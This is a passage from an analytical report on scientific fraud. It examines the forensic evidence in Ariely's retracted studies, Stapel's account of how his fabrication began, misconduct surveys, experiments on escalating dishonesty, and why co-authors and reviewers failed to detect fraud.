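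The earliest known version of the data is a spreadsheet that Ariely emailed to a co-author, Nina Mazar, on 16 February 2011. She forwarded the email to the sleuths ten years later. The spreadsheet has the same number of rows, the same mileages and the same two fonts as the posted file. Someone had therefore fabricated the mileages before Ariely sent the email, so Mazar could not have done it by editing the file she received.

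The spreadsheet's properties name Ariely as both its creator and the last person to modify it. This doesn't prove he altered the data, because Excel would also list him as creator if the company had sent plain text and he had pasted it into a new spreadsheet. He told BuzzFeed News that he couldn't remember whether the data had arrived as text or in Excel.

Mazar noticed that in her copy of the data, customers who signed at the bottom appeared more honest, the opposite of the expected result. Ariely replied that he had mistakenly switched the groups' labels while making them clearer, and asked her to switch them back. Researchers often relabel groups, and he may have just made an error. But the exchange is hard to reconcile with his later claim that his only involvement with the data was receiving the file. He has said that he does not remember the exchange.

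The spreadsheet dates from February 2011, but BuzzFeed News found that Ariely had described the study's results in a lecture at Google in July 2008 and again, with slightly different figures, in a 2009 essay. The insurer, The Hartford, dates its project with him to 2007–2008. An earlier version of the results must therefore have existed, and the file behind it could show whether the mileages were already false.

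The Hartford's account became more specific over time. In 2021 it confirmed a small project with Ariely but couldn't find any data, and it told Times Higher Education that it had no part in his analysis. By July 2023 it had found its data. Fountain reported in *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?* that the company said it had supplied records for only about 3,700 policies. The company said its data had been "manipulated inappropriately" and that someone had added fabricated records. A correction to NPR's *Everybody Lies, And That's Not Always A Bad Thing* quotes the company as saying that the changes were made after it provided the data and without its knowledge.

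If the figure of 3,700 is right, copying every row once would have produced about 7,400 rows, little more than half the published total. The Calibri half of the file alone has roughly 3,000 more rows than the company says it supplied. Someone must also have added rows in another way.

The Hartford, like Ariely, has a reputation to protect, and its archive shows what the company kept, which may differ from what an employee sent. The original message to Ariely, with the file attached, would be much better evidence than either side's account. Without it, the company's claim makes it more likely that someone altered the data after the company handed it over, but doesn't identify who did.

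Duke's investigation lasted almost three years. In *About the investigation of my work*, Ariely (2024) wrote that the committee found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used falsified data, but found that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the 2012 paper. According to a note on the statement, Duke approved it for posting, so Ariely is unlikely to have misstated the outcome.

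The committee's finding counts in Ariely's favour, because the committee could question him and, by his account, Duke had access to his email. But in his summary of the finding, Ariely doesn't explain what evidence the committee examined, what standard of proof it applied or whether it compared the published data with The Hartford's copy, and he doesn't name anyone else as responsible.

Ariely has also argued that he would never have posted the data if he had known they were fraudulent. This argument has some force, since posting the file led directly to the fraud's exposure. However, Times Higher Education reported that another co-author had kept the file, so by 2020 Ariely was not the only person who could have released it.

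### The proofreading data

The files behind the 2002 deadlines paper survived because an outsider, Kyle Hyndman, requested them in March 2006, when he was a graduate student. The following month he received three spreadsheets from Ariely's MIT email account. Hyndman passed them to Data Colada in August 2023, as he and Alberto Bisin were starting their replication.

One spreadsheet covers the proofreading experiment, known as Study 2. Sixty people each corrected three documents with 100 errors in each. Twenty had to hand in one document a week, 20 chose their own deadlines, and 20 had until the last day to hand in all three. Simonsohn and colleagues found three problems with the data besides the shortage of round numbers in the time estimates.

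The effect was implausibly large. People with weekly deadlines made an average of 136.1 corrections, compared with 71.1 for those with a single final deadline. The gap was 2.5 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people within a group typically differ. The gap in height between men and women is about 1.8 standard deviations. Of the people with weekly deadlines, 90% made more than 100 corrections, which nobody with a single final deadline did.

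Eighteen of the 20 people with a single final deadline could be paired with someone else in the group who had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents. The identification numbers in each matching pair were ten apart, so S1 matched S11 and S7 matched S17. The other two groups had no matching pairs. The file would look like this if someone had filled in ten rows, pasted a copy of them underneath and changed one pair.

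People who did well on one document did not tend to do well on the next. Researchers measure such relationships with a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The difference from the new experiment is stark:

| Measures that should go together | Correlations in the replication | Correlations in the 2002 data |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections on the three documents | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
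| Minutes spent on the three documents | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Five ratings of the task and the text | 0.63 to 0.92 | −0.29 to 0.18 |

A different group of students might respond less to deadlines, but that wouldn't explain why proofreading skill didn't carry over from one document to the next. Levelt's committee had found the same kind of failure in Stapel's questionnaires.

### Thirteen altered grades

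Study 1 compared two sections of an executive education course at MIT. One section had evenly spaced deadlines for three short papers, and students in the other set their own. The section with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades. The article also reported that students who spread out their self-imposed deadlines did better than those who did not, which suggested that the timing of the deadlines explained the difference between the sections.

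The spreadsheet for this study contains each student's final grade and the five marks that should determine it. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) worked out the grading formula from the section with fixed deadlines. The instructor had given everyone 100 for participation and averaged the five marks. A student with 90, 80, 85 and 95 on the other four would get 90.

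In the other section, the formula gave exactly the recorded grade for 36 of 49 students. The remaining 13 grades were too low by exactly 6, 10 or 20 points, or too high by exactly 4 or 10. A different marking formula would be unlikely to produce such whole-number differences, so Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had changed the grades by hand.

Twelve of the 13 changes helped the claim about spreading out deadlines. If accidental errors were equally likely to help or hurt it, the chance of at least 12 helping would be about one in 600. The changes also cancelled out, so the section's average stayed at 85.76. With the original formula restored, students classed as spreading out their deadlines averaged 84.91, significantly below the 88.76 of students with fixed deadlines.

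An instructor might still have adjusted some grades for reasons the spreadsheet doesn't record, but an earlier version of the paper makes this explanation much harder to accept. Wertenbroch published that version online in 2001, while *Psychological Science* was reviewing the manuscript, and it did not include the finding about spreading out deadlines.

The 2001 version reported the same average grades as the article published in 2002, but a slightly different t statistic from the test comparing the two sections (2.92 rather than 3.03). The restored grades give 2.92, and the spreadsheet grades give 3.03. The number of students also matches in both cases.

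Someone therefore changed the grades between the paper's submission and its publication. The published statistic already depended on the altered grades four years before Hyndman received the file, so he can be ruled out as the source of the changes without relying on his own account.

Wertenbroch still had the letters from the journal's reviewers. One reviewer had asked the authors to show that students who chose deadlines similar to the experimenter's did about as well as students who had those deadlines imposed on them, and the editor had repeated the request. The alterations produced that result. This is good evidence of why someone altered the data, though both authors could have known about the request.

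### Wertenbroch's and Ariely's responses

Wertenbroch writes that he ran one early pilot study in 1998–99 but never had the data for the published studies. He helped edit and revise the manuscript during review, which he describes as a normal division of labour at the time. He called the evidence of tampering convincing and accepted that much or all of the data were false.

Wertenbroch's claim that he had no access to the data rests largely on his own recollection. The surviving emails are consistent with it, because they show that he asked Ariely to share the files in 2006 and that the files then came from Ariely's account. Wertenbroch's documents also helped expose the alterations, though this doesn't prove that he never saw the data.

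In October 2024 Ariely refused to let Hyndman and Bisin publish an analysis of the old spreadsheet. He argued, among other things, that the files might not be the actual data, but he supplied no others. That objection is weak for Study 1, because the spreadsheet reproduces all of the study's published results.

Ariely later accepted that the data had serious anomalies. In a video on 31 August 2026, quoted by Retraction Watch, he said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. He promised to explain if he found out. Wertenbroch had asked for a retraction on 23 July, three days after seeing the sleuths' drafts. *Psychological Science* retracted the article on 2 September.

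### Identifying who altered a file

Statistical anomalies alone can't show who altered the data. The insurance mileages would have the same even spread whether a professor, an assistant or an insurance employee had typed the formula. The direction of the changes can suggest a motive, but several people may share it. Co-authors all gain from a striking result, and an assistant may want to please a supervisor.

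Dated copies can narrow down when data were altered. Ideally, an investigator has copies from before and after the change, held by people who could not have coordinated. In Gino's case, according to Harvard's expert, emails from 2010 show that the changes to one study were made within a single weekend. The two published versions of the deadlines paper narrow the change only to a period of months. Mazar's email gives only the latest possible date for the insurance fabrication, and the earliest can't be determined without establishing what The Hartford sent.

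Metadata can link a version of a file to a user account, but it is easy to misread. The reviewers' letters that Wertenbroch supplied also list "Dan Ariely" as the last user to save them, which doesn't mean he wrote them. Software usually takes the name from a setting on the computer, and other people may use that computer. The field also records only the most recent save, so if one person alters a file and another saves it later, only the second person's name appears.

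Access records, such as server logs and lists of who had passwords, can narrow down who could have made a change. They help most when few people handled the material, unlike in Hwang's case, where embryos passed from a university laboratory to a hospital.

No records of who accessed the data for either of Ariely's papers are public. For the altered grades, the most useful records would be emails or backups from 2001 showing who had the spreadsheet between the reviewers' request and the revised manuscript. Few computers or disks from that time still exist, and Ariely left MIT in 2008.

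## Confessions, surveys and experiments on whether fraud starts small

Even when investigators know who altered the data, they seldom learn how that person began. In the common gradual account, a researcher first drops a few inconvenient participants, later changes some numbers, and eventually invents whole studies. The rival early-start account is that some people fabricate data from near the beginning of their careers, and only the scale changes as they gain status and face fewer checks.

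How best to prevent fraud depends on which account is right. If fabrication grows out of questionable research practices, discouraging those practices should prevent some of it. If some people are willing to fabricate from the start, stricter rules about dropping participants will do little to stop them, and checking that the data are real will do more.

The gradual account predicts that a fabricator's early papers will contain questionable practices but no fabrication, and that the first fabrications will be small. The early-start account predicts fabrication in the earliest work. Both predict more fraudulent papers later in a career, because senior researchers publish more and have fewer people checking on them. The rise in Stapel's fraudulent output therefore doesn't favour either account.

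### Stapel's story of how he began

The most detailed evidence that fraud starts small and grows gradually is Stapel's memoir, first published in Dutch as *Ontsporing* ("Derailment"). In the English translation, *Faking Science*, Stapel (2014) writes that he was impatient and thought "one tiny little shortcut" would help, but then found himself in the wrong lane more and more often.

In *How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud*, the blogger Neuroskeptic quotes Stapel's account of the first time he faked data. Stapel was alone in his office in Groningen with results that fell short of what he wanted, even after he had used what he called "grey" methods. He changed an unexpected 2 in the data file to a 4, then a 3 to a 5. He undid the changes, made them again and ran the analysis, and he writes that when he saw the results, "the world had become logical again."

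He gave investigators a similar account. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees report that he admitted leaving out experimental conditions and variables in Amsterdam, a practice he had come to regard as unacceptable. He said his methods turned from grey to black in Groningen, and his inventions became ever crazier, faster and stranger in Tilburg.

The memoir also describes how he made up whole data sets, which he had found difficult to discuss with Levelt's committee. *Derailed*, the Association for Psychological Science's review of the book, quotes the passage. He worked at home late in the evening from a handwritten list of the effects he needed. He typed in numbers row by row, ran the analysis, and changed the numbers until the results came out as planned. He compares the habit to an addiction and describes several failed attempts to stop.

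Other writers have accepted Stapel's account that his fraud started small. Nautilus' *How ‘Tiny Shortcuts’ Are Poisoning Science* (2026) calls small adjustments to results his "gateway drug". But the essay relies on his memoir for this, so it doesn't independently confirm his account.

Readers have good reason to be cautious about the memoir. Stapel calls it a "selective, biased story", and the Association for Psychological Science's reviewers found it "transparently self-serving". His account of sliding slowly into fraud from methods he says were common in his field makes him look like an ordinary psychologist who went too far. He also partly blames the lack of supervision, comparing his situation to working beside an open jar of cookies with nobody else around.

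His memory is another problem. In 2011 he told investigators that he could no longer say how some of his papers had come about, yet the memoir describes his first fabrication down to the closed door and the individual mouse clicks. That detail doesn't prove the scene is accurate, though people may well remember a frightening first time better than years of routine. The book's last chapter also includes sentences copied from the fiction writers Raymond Carver and James Joyce without quotation marks, and it acknowledges the sources only in an appendix.

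Stapel seems to have first changed data in about 2000 or 2001. He became a professor in Groningen in 2000, and he writes that when a colleague confronted him in 2011, he had spent the previous ten years building his "secret world". The earliest Groningen article in which Noort's committee found strong signs of fraud dates from 2001, which is consistent with his account.

Stapel's Amsterdam articles are harder to reconcile with his account. Drenth's committee found signs of fraud in seven of them, the earliest from 1996, and two of the seven were also chapters of his doctoral thesis. If Stapel invented those results, he was already fabricating data around the time of his doctorate, several years before the scene in his office. His account could still be right if he only left out results that spoiled the pattern. The published numbers don't show which he did, and the original data are gone.

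The evidence about what happened after he started is firmer. He altered real answers more often in Groningen and invented entire studies more often in Tilburg. This looks like escalation, but opportunity could also explain it, because his doctoral students in Groningen often collected real data that he could alter.

### Early work in the other cases

In the other four cases, Schön's doctoral research is the only early work that a university is known to have investigated. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2004) reported that the University of Konstanz had revoked his 1998 doctorate because he had behaved "unworthily". According to Physics Today's *German physicist is stripped of his PhD* (2011), an investigation had found no evidence of misconduct in his doctoral research. The university revoked the degree under a state law that allows this if the holder later proves unworthy of it.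 Schön sued successfully, but an appeal court ruled for the university in September 2011.

The finding is not very strong evidence against an early start, because whether early work looks clean depends partly on how closely someone examines it. According to Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse*, an earlier Amsterdam committee had also found no evidence of fraud in Stapel's thesis, but Drenth's committee later found strong signs of it in two chapters.

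Even if Schön's doctoral work was honest, he had little time to slide into fraud gradually. The work the Bell Labs committee examined began in 1998, the year he received his doctorate, and by early 2000 he was publishing the same curve in different papers. A change of circumstances, such as moving to a famous laboratory where people expected striking results, would explain the timing at least as well as a gradual decline.

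Hwang's record is too short to test either account. His first human cloning paper, in 2004, already contained faked results, and the second claimed 11 cell lines instead of one, so the scale grew, as both accounts predict. But the cloned dog his team announced a few months later was real, so steady decline doesn't fully describe his record.

Someone changed 13 grades in one study in Ariely's 2002 deadlines paper, and the data for its proofreading experiment look largely invented. Nobody has established who altered either file, or whether the same person altered both, so the paper can't be used to trace how anyone came to commit fraud. If one person did both, that person had gone well beyond adjusting a few numbers by 2002.

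The allegations against Gino, which she denies, are also poor evidence on whether fraud starts small. The sleuths reported the four studies with the strongest evidence, not a representative sample from each stage of her career. Even if every allegation were true, we could learn little from the order of those studies about how any misconduct began.

### How many researchers admit misconduct

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined seven surveys that asked researchers about their own conduct. On average, 1.97% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Up to 33.7% admitted other questionable practices, depending on the question.

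Admission rates depended on how the question was worded. In surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the average rate was only 1.06%. Researchers were also more willing to admit modifying results to improve the outcome than reporting results they knew to be untrue. Fanelli concluded that many did not regard the data they had "improved" as false.

This supports one part of the gradual account, because people who don't see a line can cross it without deciding to. But the blurred line is the one between cleaning data and biasing them, and someone who throws away blank questionnaires and types in the answers can hardly mistake that for cleaning.

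Some of the surveys also asked what researchers would be willing to do. Among biomedical trainees at the University of California San Diego, 4.9% admitted modifying their results, but 81% said they would select, omit or invent data if it helped them get a grant or a publication. Because the question grouped inventing data with selecting and omitting it, we can't tell how many would have invented any. The answers are therefore only tentative evidence that many people are prepared to cheat at the start of their careers, as the early-start account requires.

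Rates of serious misconduct vary widely across more recent surveys. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey with 7,291 responses, in which only 0.2–0.3% admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity estimated the rate of fabrication or falsification at 8.3%. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code* cites three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021, that put admissions of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at 2–3%.

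*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Dutch survey, which 6,813 researchers across all fields completed. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data or results in the previous three years, and 4.2% had falsified them. Just over half (51.3%) said they had frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices. The most common was not submitting valid negative studies for publication.

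The estimate may be high partly because the survey used randomised response, a technique that hides individual answers. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession. If 520 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of them probably tossed heads. The other 20 or so come from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which gives a rate of about 4%.

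However, this technique makes the estimate less precise. In this example, chance would typically shift it by about three percentage points, and a few people who misunderstood the instructions could also inflate it. The technique doesn't always increase admissions either. Fanelli describes a survey of economists in which people questioned this way admitted no more than those questioned directly.

The Dutch survey's response rate is also a concern. The researchers could calculate it reliably only for the eight institutions that supported the survey, where 21.2% of those invited took part. People who have fabricated data may be less likely to answer a survey about research integrity, and people who care strongly about the subject may be more likely to.

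### Why a correlation does not show a sequence

The Dutch results can be broken down by seniority and field:

| Group | Frequent use of at least one questionable practice | Fabrication or falsification (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PhD candidates and junior researchers | 52.5% | 8.9% (5.0–12.6) |
| Postdocs and assistant professors | 52.3% | 7.3% (4.1–10.6) |
| Associate and full professors | 48.9% | 8.9% (5.1–12.7) |
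| Life and medical sciences | 55.3% | 10.4% (7.1–13.7) |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 50.2% | 5.7% (1.8–9.5) |
| Natural and engineering sciences | 49.4% | 7.6% (3.1–12.1) |
| Arts and humanities | 42.1% | 8.4% (1.6–15.3) |

The estimated share of researchers admitting fraud is the same for professors and junior researchers. If people slid into fraud gradually, the share might be higher among professors, who have had more time to do so. This is only weak evidence against the gradual account, because the intervals are wide, the questions covered just three years, and some fabricators will have lost their jobs or left research before becoming professors.

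Researchers in the arts and humanities reported the fewest questionable practices, but their estimated rate of fabrication or falsification was higher than that of social scientists. The intervals are wide enough that the true order of these two rates could easily be the reverse.

A more direct test would be whether the same people use questionable practices and fabricate. If a survey found that they do, questionable practices might have led to fabrication, but people who fabricate might also use questionable practices to tidy up their invented results. Or a third factor, such as indifference to the rules, might cause both. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms reported less of both, which is consistent with a common cause. Their survey covered the same three years for both kinds of conduct, so it can't show which came first.

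Questionable practices are so common that finding them in a fabricator's past proves little. At the Dutch rates, 513 of every 1,000 researchers would frequently use a questionable practice, and 83 would have fabricated or falsified something. Even if the two were unrelated, about 43 of those 83 would frequently use questionable practices. Stapel's years of questionable practices are therefore unremarkable, even if they came before any fabrication.

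The same figures show that most people who use questionable practices don't go on to fabricate, at least within three years. Even if all 83 who had fabricated or falsified started with questionable practices, the other 430 frequent users, or 84%, had done neither. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries, and found that many had engaged in questionable practices but few did so systematically. These results don't rule out escalation in a small minority, who could still account for much of the fraud.

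It is also unclear whether the same pressures lie behind both questionable practices and misconduct. In the Dutch survey, each standard deviation of extra publication pressure was associated with 22% higher odds of frequent questionable practices. For fabrication or falsification, the estimate was 9% higher odds, but the interval ran from 25% lower to 59% higher, so the association could be zero or as strong as the one with questionable practices.

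To show that scientists progress from questionable practices to fabrication, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or change how often some of them used questionable practices and see whether fabrication changed too. It would be unethical to train scientists to cheat and see what they did next, but experimenters can do something similar with AI models.

### Experiments on escalating dishonesty

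Laboratory experiments can show whether small acts of cheating lead to larger ones, at least over a short period. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues gave people several rounds of tasks in which they could cheat for money. The reward for cheating rose gradually for some participants and jumped suddenly for others. Those who faced the gradual increase cheated more. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, in which people excuse each small step with reasons they would not have accepted for one large step.

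Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, asked participants to advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds, participants earned more if their partner guessed too high, at the partner's expense. Participants exaggerated more over the rounds when doing so benefited them. Brain scans showed that the response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as the dishonesty continued. A larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next decision.

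Another set of experiments found the opposite. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues used a game in which players could bribe an official. Players were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they could do so straight away than after engaging in a milder form, possibly because a single serious act is easier to justify to oneself than a series of them.

Gino also published a paper on this subject with Max Bazerman in 2009. *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* reported that people are more likely to accept someone else's unethical behaviour if it worsens gradually, which concerns how observers react rather than how cheats develop. Gino's and Ariely's authorship is not evidence that anything is wrong with these studies, but a cautious reader may want to set them aside. The main remaining evidence would then be the work by Welsh's and Köbis's teams, which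 supports different conclusions.

Each team ran four studies, but a team repeating its own result provides weaker support than a direct replication by others. The two results could both be correct, because the tasks differed. Gradual temptation may increase overclaiming in a quiz without making people more willing to offer a large bribe.

All of these results are harder to apply to scientific fraud. A laboratory session is short and involves little money, while a scientist who fabricates data may risk a career and keep the secret for years. Participants who cheat a little may also go on to take more simply because they suffered no consequences and learned that cheating is safe, rather than because their conscience weakened.

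Stapel's memoir also fits this explanation, since he writes that nobody ever checked his work. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect questionable practices reported less fabrication and falsification. Fear of detection may have deterred them. But committing fraud could also make researchers think detection is less likely, because those who have published false data have seen how much reviewers miss.

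## Why co-authors, reviewers and editors believed the results

Colleagues of Schön, Stapel and Hwang could see odd things about their work well before anyone exposed the fraud. These colleagues usually found an innocent explanation, often a reasonable one given what they knew.

### Warning signs before exposure

According to Goodstein, Schön published a research paper every eight days from 1998 to the summer of 2001, or about 45 a year. That rate is hard to believe of a physicist who built nearly all the devices and took nearly all the measurements himself. But he had twenty collaborators, some of whom supplied him with materials, and by all accounts he worked hard.

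None of those collaborators had witnessed Schön's most important results. Christian Kloc, who grew crystals for him, told Physics Today that he had watched Schön taking measurements and working long hours in the laboratory. Seeing a colleague at work is reassuring, but it doesn't confirm that any particular data curve is real. Schön also deposited the crucial insulating layers in Germany, far from his colleagues at Bell Labs.

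The data also looked odd. Lydia Sohn, who helped expose the duplicated figures, said the data were "too clean" and resembled what one would expect "theoretically, not experimentally", as quoted in *Engineering Ethics*.

Bell Labs managers blamed sloppiness for the problems they heard about in the autumn of 2001. This explanation was easy to accept because Schön's records were indeed poor. But raw data may be missing because a researcher is careless or because he is dishonest, so having Schön repeat a measurement in front of a colleague would have been a better test.

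Internal checks at Bell Labs may also have weakened. John Rowell, a former director there, recalled that its internal review used to be far stricter than review at universities, and thought some of the old procedures had been "forgotten or abandoned". After the scandal, Bell Labs started requiring its scientists to post every manuscript on an internal server for colleagues to criticise.

The main warning sign in Stapel's case was that his hypotheses rarely failed. Only he knew where the data came from. Scientific American reported that colleagues who called his work too good to be true meant it as a compliment.

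Across his two papers, Hwang claimed a fourteenfold improvement in efficiency in little more than a year. A better technique could explain that, since new laboratory methods sometimes improve quickly.

### Results that people expected

A 2009 review in American Scientist of Eugenie Reich's book on Schön compares scientific fraud to the forged documents studied by historians of the Renaissance. A forger needs some idea of what people will accept as genuine, so a successful forgery indicates what they expected.

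Many of Schön's claims involved known effects in new materials. He claimed to have produced superconductivity, which physicists had studied for decades, in organic crystals. He claimed the same for the quantum Hall effect, known since 1980, in which a strong magnetic field makes the electrical resistance across a thin layer change in exact steps. The results were spectacular, but physicists already knew from theory what the curves should look like, which made the results easier to believe and easier to fabricate.

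Stapel's results matched expectations even more closely. The hypotheses he confirmed were typically his collaborators' own, according to Times Higher Education. Collaborators who have just argued that an effect should exist are less likely to be suspicious when it appears. The topics also appealed to people outside psychology. BioEdge cites the claim that meat eaters are more selfish than vegetarians.

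Hwang's claims extended a series of real achievements. Scottish researchers had announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and other teams soon cloned mice and cattle. Human embryos were a natural next step, so even biologists who doubted that Hwang's team would be first could still believe that some team would succeed.

### What co-authors owed their readers

The Beasley committee cleared Schön's co-authors of misconduct, but also asked whether they had taken enough care to ensure that the data were valid. It called this an "extremely difficult issue" and found no widely accepted standard to apply, so it drew up a minimal set of principles.

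The committee that investigated Schön's work reasoned that anyone who signs a paper implicitly endorses it, but that collaborators also have to trust one another. It rejected the view that every co-author is responsible for the whole of a joint project. How much each co-author should have checked depended on their expertise, seniority and part in the work. The committee found that nearly all of Schön's co-authors had met their responsibilities by that standard, but in one case it felt unqualified to decide.

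The committee examined the role of Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, most closely. It said he had acted appropriately once people brought him explicit concerns, but wondered whether he should have insisted on exceptional checks earlier, since he must have known how much attention the results would receive. Batlogg said he had asked for more data and experimental details at the time, but accepted in retrospect that this was not enough. Arthur Hebard, a physicist at the University of Florida, was among those who found it hard to understand why Batlogg never went to Konstanz to watch Schön work.

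Hebard's point is a good one because Schön could answer a request for more data by inventing more. Watching him make and measure a device would have given Batlogg evidence that didn't depend on Schön's word.

It would be unreasonable to expect the same of every co-author. Kloc sends crystals to groups around the world and can't be present whenever somebody measures one. Goodstein warned that collaborations will fail if scientists have to monitor one another, since they work together because each has different skills. He was still uneasy that so many collaborators had suspected nothing.

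A long list of authors can give readers false confidence. Schön's co-authors all relied on him for the key measurements. Stapel had 70 co-authors across his publications, and Univers reported that none of them was directly involved in the fraud.

### The dispute over "sloppy science"

The first official explanation of why Stapel went undetected for so long focused on his own conduct. In October 2011 the University of Groningen (2011) reported its committee's view that he had escaped discovery through his "calculating and manipulative style" and abuse of his position.

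A year later, the joint final report also blamed the people around him. The three committees concluded that the fraud had gone unnoticed because scientific criticism had failed in a culture of poor research. Cossins's *Social Psychology Damned Again* quotes their finding of "a general neglect of fundamental scientific standards" that ran "from the bottom to the top".

One of the committees' main complaints was verification bias, their term for using research procedures in a way that suppresses negative results. For example, a psychologist might run an experiment, find nothing, change the materials and try again until the effect appears, then report only the last attempt. Error Statistics' *Some statistical dirty laundry* (2013) is harsher than the committees were, arguing that any field that regularly works this way is a pseudoscience. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that an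 observation supports a theory only if it was a severe test of it.

Verification bias could help hide fraud as well as produce false results. If honest researchers publish only the hypotheses their results support, a fraudulent colleague whose published hypotheses are always supported looks much like everyone else.

Wolfgang Stroebe, an emeritus professor of social psychology at Utrecht University, attacked the report in Univers. He accused the committees of contradicting themselves by saying they could make no general statement about social psychology and then criticising it anyway. He also argued that the failure they described was not specific to his field. He and two colleagues had analysed 40 major fraud cases, few of them in psychology, and found that reviewers had uncovered hardly any of the 40.

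Stroebe's most striking example is John Darsee, a medical researcher. One of Darsee's papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* included a family tree with a 17-year-old father of four children, the eldest aged eight. The reviewers missed it. In another article, Darsee claimed to have obtained at least a dozen human hearts within hours of death, which investigators considered impossible. Stroebe pointed out that reviewers had missed the signs of fraud in both Darsee's and Schön's papers, yet nobody had called medicine or physics a sloppy science as a result.

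He offered three reasons why reviewers miss fraud: it is so rare that they don't consider it, they see only isolated papers by any one author, and fraudsters tend to predict plausible effects. Donald Levy, then editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, defended reviewers for not considering fraud. He told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith, and that screening every paper for fraud would badly damage scientific progress.

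An invented example shows the combined effect of fraud being rare and papers being judged in isolation. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 researchers fabricate all their results, and suspiciously neat data appear in 80% of fabricated papers but only 2% of honest ones. If reviewers read one paper by each researcher, they will see neat data from 16 fabricators and about 200 honest researchers. Reviewers who assume that a researcher with neat data is honest will be right 93% of the time. If they read two papers by each researcher, about 13 fabricators and only 4 honest researchers will have neat data in both, so most of those researchers will be fabricators.

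A run of neat results looks more suspicious with each paper if honest researchers get such data only by luck, separately each time. But a star scientist's admirers may have one explanation for every paper. Physicists who believed that Schön could make exceptionally good insulating layers had little reason to grow more suspicious with each new success.

Levelt and his fellow chairs, Drenth and Noort, replied that their critics had disputed the interpretation of the facts but not the facts. Stapel's 70 co-authors, reviewers for leading journals and the examining committees of 18 doctoral students had seen his work. Almost none of them had noticed the impossibilities and carelessness that the investigators later found, although much of it was plain in the published articles. The chairs conceded that a comparison with other fields would more than likely have shown that social psychology was not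 unique, but said that making one was outside their commission.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Stroebe's reasons explain well why reviewers didn't suspect fraud. They explain much less well why reviewers overlooked visible errors, since even a referee who trusts the author completely should question an impossible result. The Darsee family tree contained such a result, and a leading medical journal published it. The committees therefore had good grounds for criticising how scientists check one another's work, but much weaker grounds for singling out social psychology.

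### Science's review after Hwang

In 2006, *Science* asked an outside committee to examine how it had handled Hwang's two human cloning papers. John Brauman, a Stanford chemist who also chaired the journal's senior editorial board, led the committee. It read the original submissions, the reviews and the editors' notes.

*The Hwang Affair* (2006), which reproduces the committee's summary, says that the editors followed their normal procedures. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief, wrote that the editors and reviewers had made a substantially greater effort than for most papers. But the procedures rested on an "assumption of trust". In comments reported by the Progress Educational Trust, Brauman explained that reviewers look for flaws in logic or conflicts with earlier research, not for deliberate fraud. A competent fabricator can avoid both problems.

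The committee recommended a formal risk assessment for papers that *Science* was considering publishing, with extra scrutiny for the most visible ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Raising Science's bar against fraud* adds that the committee wanted higher standards for papers whose authors stood to gain financially. The committee also called for much stricter requirements on primary data, clearer statements of what each author had done, and detailed audits of selected papers and a few chosen at random.

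According to Fodor's *Panel recommends changes at Science*, Kennedy expected perhaps ten or fewer papers a year to count as high-risk. Editors would ask whether a result was highly unexpected, whether it affected current policy choices and whether it had already attracted intense public interest. Kennedy worried that losing the tradition of trust might harm science more than an occasional retraction would. He also said the new procedures would not necessarily have stopped *Science* from publishing Hwang's papers.

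Questions like these would probably have flagged Schön's and Hwang's most famous claims. They would have been less useful against Stapel, who published many of his invented results in specialist psychology journals and often gave collaborators the results they expected. Christine Laine, an editor at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, doubted that editors could identify the risky papers and thought they would end up choosing whichever ones looked suspicious to them.

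In *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, Mike Rossner, managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, argued that every paper should meet the same standard of data integrity. His journal already screened every image in every accepted manuscript for manipulation. He rejected Kennedy's claim that such screening would have found nothing wrong with Hwang's work, and printed a counterexample.

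Rossner has a good case about the photographs, since the published supplement contained four pairs of duplicates. He acknowledges that image screening has limits because images are only one kind of data. Screening could not have shown where the DNA samples came from, for instance.

In Schön's case, clearer statements of each author's role could have shown readers how much of the work depended on one person. Kennedy was also considering a rule that every co-author must take responsibility for the final manuscript. Laine noted that leading clinical journals already required authors to approve the final copy. But a co-author's approval adds little if they have seen only what a colleague chose to show them.

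Richard Rothenberg, editor of the *Annals of Epidemiology*, thought some fraud was unavoidable and called tighter controls of the usual kind "an exercise in futility". Brauman agreed that no procedure would catch everything but argued that scrutiny could still deter fraud. Of the measures in his committee's plan, the random audits are best suited to deterrence, because an author can't avoid them by submitting modest, plausible results.

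## The replication record: why failed replications seldom exposed fabrication

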